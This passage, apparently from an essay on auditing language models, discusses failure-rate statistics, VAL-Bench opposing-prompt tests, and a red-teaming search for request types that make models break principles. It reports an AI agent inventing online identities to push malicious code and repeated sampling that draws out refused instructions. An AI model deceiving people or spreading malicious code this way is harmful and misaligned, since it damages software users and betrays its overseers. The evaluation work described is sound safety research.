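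One reply is that the two kinds of finding differ, because seeing a behaviour once proves that the model is capable of it, while not seeing it proves little. This is correct as far as capability goes. AISI's agent invented online identities to push malicious code, and no amount of later good behaviour would show that it can't do this.

But showing that a model can produce a behaviour establishes little. Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling could sometimes draw useful instructions from a model on requests that it nearly always refused, so a determined tester can probably get a model to produce almost anything once. A kind answer likewise shows only that the model can be kind. A developer needs to know how often each behaviour will occur, and good and bad results count equally as evidence of that. Three failures in 600 random framings suggest a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval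 of roughly 0.1–1.5%. No failures suggest a rate below about 0.5%. Both estimates are useful only if the framings resemble real use.

A single serious failure under a realistic prompt justifies delaying a release, even if nobody knows how common the failure is, because one successful attack on widely used software can do harm that 199 harmless sessions don't undo. To conclude that the model has a harmful goal, an audit would also need to show that the failure recurs when the prompt is framed differently or that it guides a long series of actions.

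### Asking for both sides

One way to test for stability is to push a model in opposite directions. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) does this with 114,745 pairs of prompts built from sections of Wikipedia about controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Another model rates how far the two replies agree, from −2 to 2, and the average is converted to a score from 0 to 100. A pair scores 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses only one.

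Refusals could therefore inflate the scores. Since the benchmark's results include refusal rates, we can remove those pairs and see what is left.

| Model | Score | Pairs with a refusal | Score without those pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 45.5% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 11.1% | 69 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 57.4 | 3.0% | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.9% | 26 |
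| o4-mini | 12.0 | 6.4% | 9 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but the gap between Claude and OpenAI's models barely changes when refusals are excluded. Claude Sonnet 4's score is also raised by replies saying that it lacks information, which it gave on both sides of 15% of pairs. Even if all of those pairs had received full marks, its score on the rest would be about 63. The judge gave an average of only 81.5 to replies written to agree completely, so Claude's scores are closer to the practical maximum than they look.

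It is less clear that a low score indicates unstable values. The prompts tell the model to explain why it believes something, so a model that writes a good case for each side may just be following instructions. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can score highly while holding values that many people find undesirable. The benchmark shows whether a user can get a model to endorse either side of an issue by asking. This matters a lot for advice, but it doesn't show which side the model would favour without a leading prompt. *VALCON* (2026) extends the approach from opposing prompts to opposing roles, which would help to separate a model's values from the role it is playing.

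### Searching for failures

Random sampling is inefficient because most framings cause no violation. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for types of ordinary request that make a model break a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." One model proposes a type, such as requests in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris. Another writes 16 realistic requests of that type, the target model answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates the principle. The search then favors the types with the worst scores, either by retraining the model that proposes them or by having a strong model work out what the worst-scoring requests have in common.

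Searching for types of request that make a model fail addresses weaknesses in both of the usual methods. A fixed list of test questions is too short to catch rare failures, and a program that optimises one prompt until the model fails tends to produce text that no user would type. A type of request is broad enough that real users could send one by chance.

The team tested seven models. When asked for ten grey-market (unofficial but legal) car businesses, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested altering odometers and helping to stage accidents. GPT-4.1 Mini included improvised blades in a list of prison survival items. With 102,400 queries per run, both search methods found worse types than random sampling did in every comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B and a principle against advocating AI supremacy, the worst type found by random sampling scored 2.87, while the worst found by the two search methods scored 11.7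 and 10.9. These scores have no natural unit and aren't failure rates.

Some failures don't reveal a model's values. Llama said that AI would rule humanity, but the user had asked in Chinese for a timeline covering hundreds or thousands of years, which invites science fiction. The suggestions of illegal car businesses are harder to excuse because the user had asked for legal ones.

After finding a type of request on which a model fails, auditors also need to know how common that type is to predict how often the model will fail. Suppose it accounts for one request in 100,000 and the model fails on 60% of them. A service with ten million requests a day would then have 60 failures a day, yet a random audit of 600 requests would have only a 0.6% chance of including even one request of that type. Searching for failures is better than random sampling at finding such problems, but a search that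 finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, because its result depends on how good the search was. Rahn and colleagues also modelled their requests on the opening messages of public chats, so their search doesn't cover long agent tasks, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Reporting more than an average

An average rate of harmful replies can hide large differences between framings. Suppose one model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time under every framing, while another always does so under one framing in 100 and never under the rest. Both average 1%. If auditors try 50 random framings ten times each, they have a 99% chance of seeing a harmful reply from the first model but only a 39% chance of seeing one from the second. The second model is also far more useful to an attacker, who needs to find the bad framing only once. Auditors should therefore report the spread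 across framings and the worst result, as well as the average.

An audit's worst result means little unless auditors report how many framings they tried, since trying more usually turns up something worse. Otherwise, a developer that tested 1,000 framings could look more careless than one that tested 50, even if their models were identical. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues would allow a fairer comparison by estimating the worst result each model would give over the same number of queries.

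Kaplan found that averaging across kinds of behaviour causes a similar problem. In a preliminary test covering seven kinds, harmful fine-tuning clearly changed two, self-interest and acceptance of oversight, but the overall score did not change. He also recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to show how large a difference arises by chance. When a test finds no change, he recommends stating how large a change it could have missed. He found that most of the noise came from the model rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

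Kaplan's method measures change, which avoids some of the difficulties of measuring values directly. A judge's biases, for example, mostly cancel out if they are the same before and after an update. Regular comparisons are useful because providers can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But a comparison only shows whether the model still behaves as it did at the last audit. If that audit used 50 framings and missed a disposition that appears in one framing in 200, repeating the same 50 will probably miss it again.
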